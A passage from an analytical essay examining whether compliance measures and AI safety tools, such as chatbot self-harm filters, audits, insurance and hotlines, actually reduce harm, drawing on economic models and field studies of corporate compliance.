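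Even in this favorable case, making a tool available hasn't been enough. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the total. The UK's online safety codes now require services to use hash matching. But hash matching relies on a list of known images, so it can't catch new ones. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports about people who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

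Some companies found material but sent reports that investigators could hardly use. Amazon's AI services sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in training data, with no actionable information about offenders or victims. More than half of the reports from Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, did not have enough information to show where the offense took place. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

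It is also hard to show how many children the scanning protects. Patrick Breyer, a longtime opponent of scanning private messages, writes in his *Chat control evaluation report* that the European Commission's 2025 report on the practice found the available data "insufficient" to judge whether the scanning was proportionate. He adds that the Commission could not link the scanning to convictions.

Nonprofits compile these lists, and they don't earn more by exaggerating what the lists can catch, whereas a vendor selling a self-harm filter might.

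### Insurers with their own money at stake

An insurer that has agreed to pay for a harm has to care whether the deployer's filter works, while a deployer that doesn't bear the cost may not. The insurer could charge companies less if their tools pass a test, refuse to cover those whose tools fail, and compare claims across customers to see which tools were worth having. Rune Kvist, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), told Fortune in 2025 that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", and that insurers can often make customers take particular steps.

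AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements in six areas, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?*. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first voice company to receive certification with insurance attached, and it contributes to the standard's voice requirements. Certification also pools knowledge, because it puts a system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests modeled on documented failures of real AI products. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports ElevenLabs' claim that the results persuaded unnamed "leading insurers" to cover what its customers' agents do.

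A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block their bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A vendor that did this would lose money whenever its tool missed something expensive, while one that only sold software subscriptions might not.

Most of the insurance market has been moving the other way. Lyons explains that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer Berkley had already introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion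 for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July a Verisk executive who helped write the standard clauses did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the article expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are now writing explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

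If the companion company's policy has the broad exclusion, its insurer won't pay when a family sues over a suicide, so the insurer has little reason to ask about the filter. The company then bears the whole loss, which could make it more careful. But a start-up with little money may go bankrupt. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study of organizations that US federal courts convicted from 1984 to 1990, in which 35.7% had too little money to pay for the damage their crimes caused.

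Insurers that want to cover AI don't yet know which tools to demand. They have little history of losses to learn from, and their existing security checklists may not help much. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. There are initial signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover, but IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports that common approaches will probably take time to develop. Insurers may also worry about a filter that many customers share, since one blind spot could produce claims from all of them at once.

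More data would help with all of this, but insurers would still pay only for claims, and many teenagers harmed by a chatbot will never bring one. An insurer also saves as much when its customer wins a lawsuit as when the harm never happens. If courts came to accept a well-known filter on its default settings as adequate detection, insurers would have good reason to require it, but much less reason to ask for a lower threshold or for someone to read the flags.

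## The case that it depends on enforcement: a model with numbers

On the third view, the same tool can be cosmetic at one company and real at another, depending on whether anyone can prove harm and make someone pay for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this, with illustrative figures in Indian rupees. A company can spend 100 million rupees a year on data safeguards. If it doesn't, it risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a breach happens and the regulator both detects and punishes it. Skipping the safeguards then costs the company an expected 525 million, so it pays for them. It would do so at any chance above about 3%, so with fines this large, the decision depends mainly on whether the regulator can catch violations.

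In that example, the company can't affect the chance that the regulator catches it, but companies that sell AI often can, because they decide how much outsiders get to see. Burnat and Davidson (2026) built a model of this problem in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*.

### The players and what they want

In the model, an AI vendor sells an AI system to a deployer, and both companies make choices. In the companion example, the AI vendor would be the developer that rents out the AI model, not a tool vendor. The regulator makes no choices, and its penalties and audit powers are fixed from the start.

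The AI vendor moves first. It chooses its auditability, meaning how much outsiders can check through documentation, test results and access to the system. It also chooses its mitigation, the work that makes harm less likely, such as training the model to respond well when a teenager hints at suicide. The deployer sees both choices and buys the system only if its auditability reaches a minimum, which might come from procurement rules or a certification scheme. If it buys, it then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and there is usable evidence of it, the regulator penalizes the AI vendor.

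The AI vendor gains from the sale and pays for auditability and mitigation. Its expected penalty rises with both the chance of harm and the chance of evidence. The deployer gains from using the system, pays for integration and monitoring, and loses money when harm happens. It can recover part of that loss if it has evidence. Switching costs reduce the amount it recovers, because a deployer that can't afford to leave its AI vendor has little leverage.

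The chance of harm is q = θ − e, where θ is the risk before any mitigation and e is mitigation. The chance of usable evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where t is auditability, m is monitoring, and α and β measure how much evidence a unit of each produces. With no auditability and no monitoring there is no evidence, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. When there is evidence, the deployer can recover a fraction δ/(1 + s) of its loss, where s is the switching cost and δ is the fraction it could recover if switching were free. At s = 9 it recovers a tenth of δ.

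### Why the AI vendor stops at the minimum

Auditability above the minimum doesn't increase the AI vendor's sales, but it costs money and produces evidence against the vendor. The AI vendor therefore provides exactly the minimum, which is 0.2 in the paper's worked example. With high switching costs, raising auditability to 0.3 without changing mitigation would leave the AI vendor's revenue the same, but increase its spending on auditability from 0.020 to 0.045 and its expected penalty from about 0.076 to 0.104.

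Mitigation does save the AI vendor money, because less harm means fewer penalties. It keeps adding mitigation until the next unit would cost more than it saves. The deployer does the same with monitoring, weighing the cost against the money it expects to recover. Their choices satisfy two conditions:

k_m × m = κ × (θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β × exp(−αt − βm)

e = (λF/k_e) × [1 − exp(−αt − βm)/(1 + βm) + Δ], up to a maximum of θ

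Here k_m and k_e set the costs of monitoring and mitigation, κ is the size of the deployer's loss, and λF is the size of the penalties. Δ is the strength of independent audits. These audits expose the AI vendor to penalties without relying on the deployer or on access that the vendor controls.

The first condition implies that the deployer monitors less when switching is expensive or harm is unlikely. The second implies that the AI vendor mitigates more when penalties are large and evidence is likely. The term 1 + βm appears because the AI vendor anticipates that a safer system gives the deployer less reason to monitor. Mitigation therefore reduces both the chance of harm and the chance that anyone can prove it.

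Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when an AI vendor meets the visible minimum but mitigates less than would be best for society. High switching costs make proxy compliance worse because they discourage monitoring, which leads to less evidence and fewer penalties.

In the model, the AI vendor's costs don't include the deployer's compensation or the loss of a customer, so monitoring puts pressure on the vendor only by giving the regulator evidence. Real vendors presumably want to keep their customers, so the regulator may matter less than it does in the model.

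### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson set the initial risk θ at 0.6, the minimum auditability at 0.2 and the other constants at 1, then vary switching costs and audits. With these numbers, society does best when mitigation is 0.6, which removes all the harm. An expected harm of 0.37 means a 37% chance of harm.

| Setting | Switching cost s | Audit strength Δ | Monitoring m | Mitigation e | Expected harm |
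|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Lower switching costs, no audit | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Lower switching costs, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

When switching costs are high, the deployer can recover so little that it hardly monitors. Lowering those costs cuts expected harm by about 27%. Adding the audit removes the remaining expected harm, so the deployer has nothing left to find and stops monitoring.

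The last row combines two reforms, but the audit alone would be enough, since in this example an audit strength of about 0.42 eliminates harm at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson call audit rights the strongest single lever in their model, though that is partly because of how they define them. Δ stands for an audit that already works, and at a strength of 1 it exposes the AI vendor to more than the full penalty for every harm. Burnat and Davidson describe the combined figure as an index of exposure, not a probability.

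Full mitigation also costs the AI vendor more. Under the paper's formulas, the vendor's total costs, including expected penalties, rise from about 0.12 in the first setting to 0.20 in the last. If the sale is worth only 0.15 to the vendor, the strong audit will drive it out of the market, which also prevents the harm but leaves deployers without the system.

In this model, the visible requirement reduces harm even without an audit. With high switching costs, raising the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower expected harm from 0.37 to about 0.19. This result depends on the assumption that auditability always produces some evidence. Krawiec worried about structures that a firm can set up without revealing anything, and for those α would be close to zero.

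Mandatory incident reporting gives the regulator another source of evidence. It adds μρ/k_e to the formula for mitigation, where ρ is the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form and μ is the size of the resulting penalty. If μ is 1 and ρ is 0.2, expected harm in the first setting falls from 0.37 to about 0.19. A duty to report reduces harm much less if the reports are unusable, like the many reports from Character Technologies that didn't show NCMEC where the offense took place.

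Liability for outcomes works the same way, except that the harm itself triggers the payment. The AI vendor can't reduce that payment by limiting what outsiders can inspect, so liability still has an effect when monitoring is weak. This resembles Krawiec's proposal to hold firms liable regardless of the precautions they took. Burnat and Davidson treat it as a benchmark because plaintiffs under actual liability laws still have to prove their case.

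### How hard it is to switch

The switching costs of 9 and 1 are invented, and nobody has measured s for a real deployer. Studies of how companies change models give a rough idea of where s might be high.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied open-source applications whose developers had to replace a model because its provider was shutting it down. The median number of added lines of code was 6 for applications that only sent prompts, 63 for agents, and 693 for applications built on a fine-tuned model (one trained further on the application's own examples). Among the changes that named a new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and developers whose application had broken were no more likely than others to switch.

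Lines of code understate the work of replacing a model in a business. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose company had replaced the model in a live application in the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 13% said it took almost none. In 45% of cases, the company had to rework the application because performance dropped, or it went back to the old model.

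Fewer than 1% of cloud customers, who often face similar technical problems, switch provider each year, according to *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) by the CMA, the UK competition regulator. That may be changing, as Amazon and Microsoft have since agreed to remove the fees they charge UK customers for taking their data out when they switch. AI coding agents should also reduce the engineering work of switching "at least to a degree", according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

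Other evidence suggests that switching is easy. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports a test that sent the same long conversation history to two providers. The new provider charged far more than the old one, but only because the old one had already stored the text. When neither had a stored copy, the new provider was about 45% cheaper. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that four popular apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, all used a mix of models. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese model, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

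However, some customers may stay because they prefer the model they have. The same paper reports that closed models still handled about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter in mid-2025, although switching there is fairly easy and closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. Kim's 8% is therefore only weak evidence of high switching costs.

A companion company that sends prompts to a standard model could probably switch to another developer's model at low cost. If it had spent months fine-tuning the model to play a particular character, its switching cost would be much closer to the high-cost setting. Replacing a filter should usually be easier than replacing a model, since a filter takes in text and returns a score, but the company would still have to reset and retest its thresholds. Replacing the filter would be harder if it came as part of a larger platform, and the analyst Jonathan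 Care expects more filters to come that way.

### Adding a bought safety tool

Burnat and Davidson don't include tool vendors in their model, but their equations can show what would happen if a deployer bought a tool to make monitoring cheaper. The results below are new calculations, not figures from their paper.

Suppose a tool cuts the cost of monitoring, k_m, from 1 to 0.1. With a switching cost of 9 and no audit, monitoring rises from 0.03 to 0.15, mitigation rises from 0.23 to 0.39, and expected harm falls from 0.37 to about 0.21. In this model, removing the switching cost would have the same effect on harm.

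The table gives expected harm with and without the tool under different kinds of enforcement.

| Setting | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no penalties | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High switching costs, half the penalties | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| High switching costs, full penalties | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Lower switching costs, full penalties | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High switching costs, full penalties, weak audit (Δ = 0.2) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
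| High switching costs, full penalties, strong audit (Δ of 0.42 or more) | 0 | 0 |

The tool helps most when a regulator will act on good evidence but can't gather enough itself. Without penalties, nobody uses the tool's evidence against the AI vendor, and if the audit is already strong, the evidence is unnecessary. If penalties were halved, harm with the tool would rise to 0.36, almost as high as it was without the tool at full penalties.

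A tool that produces no usable evidence can increase expected harm. Suppose the companion company's staff stop reading a sample of conversations when the company buys a dashboard that only counts messages. Monitoring then produces no usable evidence, so β is 0, and expected harm rises from 0.37 to about 0.42, however cheap the dashboard is. If the staff kept reading the sample, expected harm would stay at 0.37 and the dashboard would be only cosmetic.

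These calculations treat the tool only as a source of evidence. A filter that blocks dangerous replies also reduces harm directly, whether or not a regulator is checking. If it cut the initial risk from 0.6 to 0.3, expected harm in the high-switching-cost setting would fall from 0.37 to about 0.10. The AI vendor would do slightly less mitigation of its own, because the deployer would have less harm to look for. The view that a tool's effect depends on enforcement is therefore strongest for logs, tests and dashboards, which are also the tools that most worry people who expect cosmetic compliance.

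A more serious problem is that the model assumes the deployer's evidence can be used only against the AI vendor. The companion company's filter also records the company's own failures. If a regulator could fine the company based on its logs, the company might not want even cheap monitoring, for the reason Arlen and Kraakman gave about recording brokers' calls.

The state laws on companion chatbots apply to the operator, so it may be more realistic to put the companion company in the AI vendor's place in the model. The filter is then the visible minimum, and monitoring is left to teenagers and their parents, who can hardly monitor at all and would find it difficult to recover anything. With no monitoring and no audit, expected harm is again about 0.42. The company would buy the filter the law requires and have little reason to spend more on making it work.

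### Competition, weak rules and repeated audits

Burnat and Davidson chose their constants for illustration rather than estimating them from data, so an expected harm of 0.37 doesn't describe any real product. They do offer testable predictions. For example, the gap between the performance AI vendors report and what outsiders measure should narrow when outside evaluators get better access. The model also has only one AI vendor and one period, and both simplifications seem to matter in other models.

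*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak safety rule can make a product less safe if it applies only to deployers. To illustrate this using the paper's formulas, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which a developer and a deployer split equally, and adding x units costs either of them x²/2. Without a rule, each adds half a unit, for a total of 1. A regulator then requires the deployer's product to reach 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer will supply all 0.9 itself, because its revenue of 0.45 exceeds its cost of 0.405. The developer earns 0.45 instead of 0.375, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Well-chosen minimums for both companies can prevent this.

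Detection laws for companion chatbots could backfire in this way if developers came to rely on their customers' filters. But *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found no such effect in a model where several deployers compete. Competition generally leads the deployers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, while the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. In the model, a minimum standard never lowers total investment in safety, though a very strict one may drive companies away. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the deployer money, which is doubtful when nobody connects a teenager's suicide attempt to a chatbot. He or she also assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties, so neither model shows what happens when a regulator rarely checks.

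In the simulations in *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), regulators tend to stop overseeing AI companies as oversight becomes more expensive. Burnat and Davidson hold enforcement fixed, so their model can show what a strong audit would achieve but not whether a government would keep paying for one.

Companies can also learn to game repeated audits. Burnat and Davidson's *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026) simulates some of the ways. A company that knows which months the auditor will check can report honestly in those months and exaggerate in the others. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the months at random and keeping them secret. A company can also report on fewer cases, which makes the auditor allow for more chance variation. Under the benchmark's rule, if a company reports a catch rate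 of 40% and the true rate is 35%, the auditor would flag the gap in a report on 1,000 cases but not in one on 100.

Even an audit with a secret schedule and large samples depends on the auditor's independence, and Burnat and Davidson accept that a captured auditor adds little to Δ. If capture reduced an audit's strength from 0.42 to 0.2, expected harm with high switching costs would rise from zero to about 0.19, but the company could still say that an outside firm had audited it.

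## Have compliance programs reduced misconduct?

Models can show how firms would behave under given assumptions, but not whether compliance programs have actually reduced misconduct. For a long time, few researchers tested whether they had. In 2003, Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the structures recommended by the US Sentencing Guidelines, and none found that those structures deterred lawbreaking. Researchers have since run randomized experiments, which provide better evidence of cause and effect, and their results are more mixed.

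### Three studies of recorded violations

M. Cash Mathews published the first of the three in 1987. She compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations, and how they enforced them, with the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies brought against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. Corporations whose codes required employees to sign compliance affidavits, or mentioned protecting the company's reputation, even tended to have more violations. One of Mathews' explanations was that law-abiding executives may feel less need to tell people about their good reputation. Her data predate the Guidelines, which took effect in 1991, so the firms she studied had written their codes without that incentive.

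Marie McKendall and John Wagner's 1997 study of corporate illegality found no deterrent effect either. The most direct test, which McKendall later ran with Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers, compared firms' programs with their workplace safety violations over time. They measured every element that the Guidelines recommend except the appointment of a specific person to run the program. The programs had no effect on violations overall. The one robust finding was that firms with more of the recommended structures had more violations that were either willful, meaning the employer committed them knowingly, or repeated.

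Managers are more likely to know about violations of this kind, so the three researchers speculated that some firms use compliance programs to hide managers' involvement or reduce the firm's liability. That could be true, but the correlation doesn't show that programs cause violations, because several other things would produce it. Firms often adopt a program after they get caught, sometimes because a settlement requires it. Firms with many dangerous sites have more accidents, more inspections, and more reason to hire compliance staff. A program also creates records, which can make it easier for an inspector to prove that the employer knew about a hazard.

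The last of these could make a successful program look harmful. Suppose a firm commits 100 violations a year and inspectors find 10% of them, so 10 are recorded. A new program cuts violations to 60, but its paperwork helps inspectors find 25% of them, so 15 are recorded. Recorded violations have risen by 50% even though actual violations have fallen by 40%.

The same problem weakens the finding of no effect, since better detection could hide a real improvement. It will also affect comparisons of companion chatbots by incident count. A company that reads its logs might report 200 badly handled conversations about suicide, while one that keeps no logs would report none.

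Favorable correlations deserve the same suspicion. A study of 7,089 Korean organizations found fewer security incidents at those that spent more time on security training, but well-run organizations probably do more training and also have better technical defenses. Broad trends are even weaker evidence, because nobody knows how much crime there would have been without compliance programs. *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs* (Stucke, 2014) pointed out that corporate crime remained pervasive after two decades of legal incentives for compliance. Over roughly that period, one association of compliance officers grew from 19 members to more than 1,200.

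### What employees do with codes and policies

When Krawiec wrote, more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code. Studies disagreed about whether these codes changed behavior, and many relied on hypothetical dilemmas or asked people whether they thought codes mattered. Koetz (2025) describes much the same disagreement more than twenty years later.

Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each, asking for examples of times when their company's code of conduct had changed what they did. They had been with their companies for 13 years on average, yet they could not name specific occasions, and the great majority said the code had not changed their behavior. Some had never looked anything up in it. Schwartz concluded that codes change behavior only "on very rare occasions". But his method could easily have missed some effects, because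 people don't always know why they turned down a gift from a supplier, and he had no comparison group of employees who had worked without a code.

*Is Less More?* (Koebis, Oded and colleagues, 2025) did have a comparison group. The researchers worked with an international technology company. According to *Study*, an account of the research on the trade blog Radical Compliance, the company was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy. They randomly divided 1,235 employees into four groups. One got a 19-page policy in ordinary legal language, one got a two-page version, one got a one-page illustrated summary, and one got no policy. Everyone then answered questions about the rules and played a bribery game with real rewards.

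None of the three policy versions improved employees' knowledge or reduced bribery in the game, compared with no policy. Employees' choices followed what they believed was normal at the company. This second result is less certain than the first because the researchers randomized the policies but not the beliefs. People who are willing to pay a bribe may also be more inclined to believe that others do it.

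The experiment has other limits. Employees at one company read the policy once, and a game is a poor substitute for dealing with a real official who wants money. The group without a policy scored about as well on the questions as everyone else, so common sense may have been enough to answer many of them, leaving little for a policy to add. Still, the result casts doubt on counting signed policy acknowledgements as evidence of prevention.

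Research on diversity training was at a similar stage in 2001, when Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed twenty studies. Training often made participants more aware of diversity issues, but there was little evidence that it changed their attitudes or behavior. Bezrukova and Jehn thought it was too early to draw general conclusions.

### Training from a vendor, tested against no training

The research that comes closest to testing a purchased safety product is on anti-phishing training. Phishing emails trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. The training is a multibillion-dollar market, and organizations buy it partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. In the most common form, an organization sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a training page. Researchers can count the clicks, although clicking is a mistake rather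 than misconduct, since the employee gains nothing by it.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month study of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, using ten different fake phishing emails. The hospital system used an annual course from the commercial vendor KnowBe4 and training pages from another, Proofpoint, that appeared after an employee clicked. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. When they clicked, four groups saw training pages that were either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error message.

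Training reduced the share of employees who clicked on phishing emails by only about 2 percentage points. Having recently taken the annual course made no detectable difference. A typical email fooled about 10% of recipients, so training may have prevented about one click in six. But an attacker may need only one person to click, and in an organization of 10,000, hundreds still would.

Ho and colleagues also saw why the effect was so small. Only employees who clicked got any training, so about 90% got none in a typical month, although more than half clicked at least once during the study. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email. However, they may have been more careful to begin with, and Ho and colleagues don't know whether requiring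 the others to finish would help them.

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training made people more likely to fall for phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports a benefit, but attributes it to the regular reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the material. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training made people less likely to give away their university passwords than either rule-based training or no training. However, that experiment tested people only ten days after the training, and other studies have found that what people learn about security fades within months.

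Some of the fake emails sent to employees at UC San Diego Health fooled 1% or 2% of them, and others fooled about 30%. If an organization sent an email that was hard to spot in January and an easy one in June, its click rate could fall sharply even if nobody had learned anything, and the vendor could present the drop as evidence that its training worked. Several early studies that reported success had no untrained group for comparison, so they couldn't rule this out.

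Lain and colleagues also found that letting employees report suspicious emails worked. The company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. The company needed only a few employees to notice an attack and somebody to deal with their reports.

### Firms that learned they had been noticed

Most compliance programs assume that a firm will act if it finds evidence of a crime. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) tested this in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance* by sending Japanese construction companies statistical evidence that they were rigging bids for government work.

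Japan's infrastructure ministry gives each contract to the bidder with the highest ratio of quality to price, as long as the price is below a secret maximum. When firms compete, the outcome of a near tie is close to random, so narrow losers should on average have bid the same price as narrow winners. When firms collude, they choose the winner beforehand and the others lose on purpose. Suppose the chosen winner has a quality score of 110 and bids 100 million yen. A firm with a score of 130 then has to bid more than 118 million yen to lose. Higher average prices among narrow losers therefore suggest collusion.

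Kawai and Nakabayashi ran this test and a related one on just over 4,000 firms. Of these, 1,143 failed at least one, and after looking at each firm's data they kept the 240 they felt confident about. They sorted the 240 into groups that often bid together, matched similar groups in pairs, and randomly picked one group from each pair. In February 2019 they wrote to the 107 firms in the chosen groups. They explained the test and showed each firm its own results next to those of a paving company prosecuted for bid-rigging. They also asked whether such tests might help the firm comply with antitrust law. The other 133 firms got no letter.

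Kawai and Nakabayashi concluded that the firms had probably kept colluding despite the letters and hidden the evidence. The suspicious price gap shrank from 2.0% to 0.3% among firms that got a letter, but only from 1.9% to 1.4% among those that did not. Yet winning bids stayed at about 95% of the ministry's maximum, although prices usually drop when a cartel breaks up. After the letters, losing bidders more often bid above the maximum. Those bids could not win or produce the near ties used in the test.

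The statistics support this moderately well. The change in the first test was more extreme than the changes expected under about 95% of the other ways the letters could have been assigned, and the rise in invalid bids was similarly unusual. The second test showed no clear effect. Nobody caught the firms colluding after the letters, so their continued collusion is inferred from prices.

The study also tested an unusual situation. The typical firm probably had between 55 and 80 employees, so it may not have had much of a compliance program. The letter came from academics who made no threats and told nobody else. By contrast, dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange changed their pricing almost immediately after newspapers reported that they might be colluding, and banks stopped understating the interest rates they reported for LIBOR, a benchmark, after similar press coverage. Kawai and Nakabayashi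 suggest that internal compliance may do little without publicity or the prospect of official action.

The evasion also left a trace, because bids that cannot win are much like missing bids, which regulators already treat as a sign of collusion. A cartel that has to pass several tests at once may find collusion harder and less profitable.

### Calling the hotline

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of 250 randomly chosen large US companies. Over two months, he sent nearly all of them four inquiries, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Each described possible misconduct and asked what to do about it. He met at least one obstacle at a fifth of the companies, such as a disconnected phone number, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong page. Some of these obstacles made it impossible to report anything through that channel.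 But more than 90% of the companies responded in good time, and Soltes thinks claims that companies routinely ignore such reports are exaggerated.

More than 90% of the companies in the sample had hired an outside firm to run their hotline, and most of these hotlines worked, at least as far as the first reply. If the cosmetic view were right, we would expect them to be empty, because they are bought from outside, US law effectively requires listed companies to have one, and prosecutors give credit for it. The failures fit the cosmetic view better. A company that never calls its own hotline won't find out that the number is dead, and regulators historically didn't call either. Soltes also found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, and that these companies were more likely to have recent violations or signs of weak internal controls.

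He probably overestimated how well hotlines work, since he tested only large companies that took reports online or by email. A company can also reply to a report without investigating it. A forensic audit manager at the home security company ADT wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but that before 2014 nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one scheme that cost the company more than $100,000, and he thought a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Anonymous callers may get less attention too. In an experiment described by strategy+business, company directors read a hypothetical complaint about fraudulent accounts. They would spend about $40,000 investigating it if the complainant gave a name and $24,000 if not.

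There is some evidence that tips shorten fraud. In figures Soltes cites from an association of fraud examiners, the median fraud had lasted 17 months if a tip exposed it, 24 months if external auditors found it, and 36 months if the police found it. Some of that gap may arise because frauds visible to many colleagues are easier to catch by any method.

### Programs that people had to answer for

The most useful favorable study, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), compares the parts of diversity programs with each other. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly surveyed 708 private workplaces about their diversity measures and matched the answers with workforce figures that the employers had filed with the federal government from 1971 to 2002. They could then see whether the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management rose after an employer adopted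 a measure.

Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' evaluations did the least. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains came when employers made somebody responsible for progress, through an affirmative action plan, a diversity committee or dedicated staff. Training and the other measures also worked better at those employers. The employers chose their own measures, so those that appointed staff may simply have cared more. The share of managers from each group is also an imperfect measure of discrimination. But Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed the same workplaces for decades, which makes their results more convincing than a comparison at one point in time. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers didn't consider whether companies had put someone in charge when they studied safety violations, so they may have missed the part of a program that matters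 most.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves, using the years 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if the facilities had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

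The finding about close monitoring supports the view that everything depends on enforcement, but the finding about threats complicates it. A facility that promises to behave because a regulator has just threatened it may only want the regulator to leave it alone. Selection could explain part of this, since facilities that volunteer are probably better run. Either way, Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but not replace it. The companies that most need to change are the least likely to do so just because they promised.

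Two field experiments on bribery are encouraging, though neither tested a standard compliance program. *Do better managers bribe less?* (Malesky, 2026) reports that Vietnamese firms randomly assigned to a management course later paid less than one-fifth as much in monthly bribes as a placebo group, a difference of $227. They also complied better with regulations. The bribe figures come from the firms' own accounting books, so the course may have changed what firms recorded as well as what they paid. Still, the management course seems to have done more than an anti-bribery policy did at the technology company.

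The other experiment, reported in *Bribery in the Workplace* (Dakhlallah, 2024), took place in the maternity wards of five Moroccan public hospitals. Health workers learned how common bribery was in their ward and faced the threat that coworkers would find out if they took bribes. Bribery fell significantly in wards where it had been common and stayed the same where it had been rare. Five hospitals is a small sample, but the result fits the case of the NASDAQ dealers, who also changed their behavior once other people could see it.

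### How much of this applies to filters

None of these studies tested software that inspects messages, and the most discouraging results apply to it least. Codes, policies and phishing lessons fail largely because people don't read them, forget them or don't think they matter, while a filter set to block works regardless of what people read, remember or believe. Radical Compliance's *More Thoughts on Policies* draws this distinction for ordinary companies, and recommends accounting software that blocks payment to a supplier until someone has completed the background checks. Its argument is sensible, though it rests on experience rather than a trial. The finding that 1,235 employees learned nothing from an anti-bribery policy doesn't show that a self-harm filter catches nothing.

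The same results apply much more directly to the staff who use safety tools. Some employees closed a training page within ten seconds, which suggests that managers may not study a safety dashboard either. The research on responsibility probably carries over too, since somebody has to choose a filter's threshold and check it again after an upgrade. Making one named person at the companion company answerable for what happens to suicidal users may do more good than adding a second filter. But this is an extrapolation from studies of hiring and promotion.

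A classifier can't collude, but the company that configures it can conceal problems, as the Japanese builders did. If a regulator tests companion chatbots with a known set of messages about suicide, a company can tune its filter to those messages and change nothing else. Its score would improve, as the builders' did, but teenagers who phrased things differently would get the same replies as before.

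The most transferable part of these studies is their method. Researchers learned how little phishing lessons achieved by including an untrained comparison group, and they found which hotlines didn't work by sending nearly a thousand test inquiries. Both methods would be easier to use with software. A company could randomly assign users to one of two filter thresholds and compare how many in each group get help, though it would be hard to justify giving some suicidal teenagers no filter. It could also send its own chatbot test messages every week, which would at least reveal a filter that had stopped working.

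## Do the tools catch the harm they are sold to catch?

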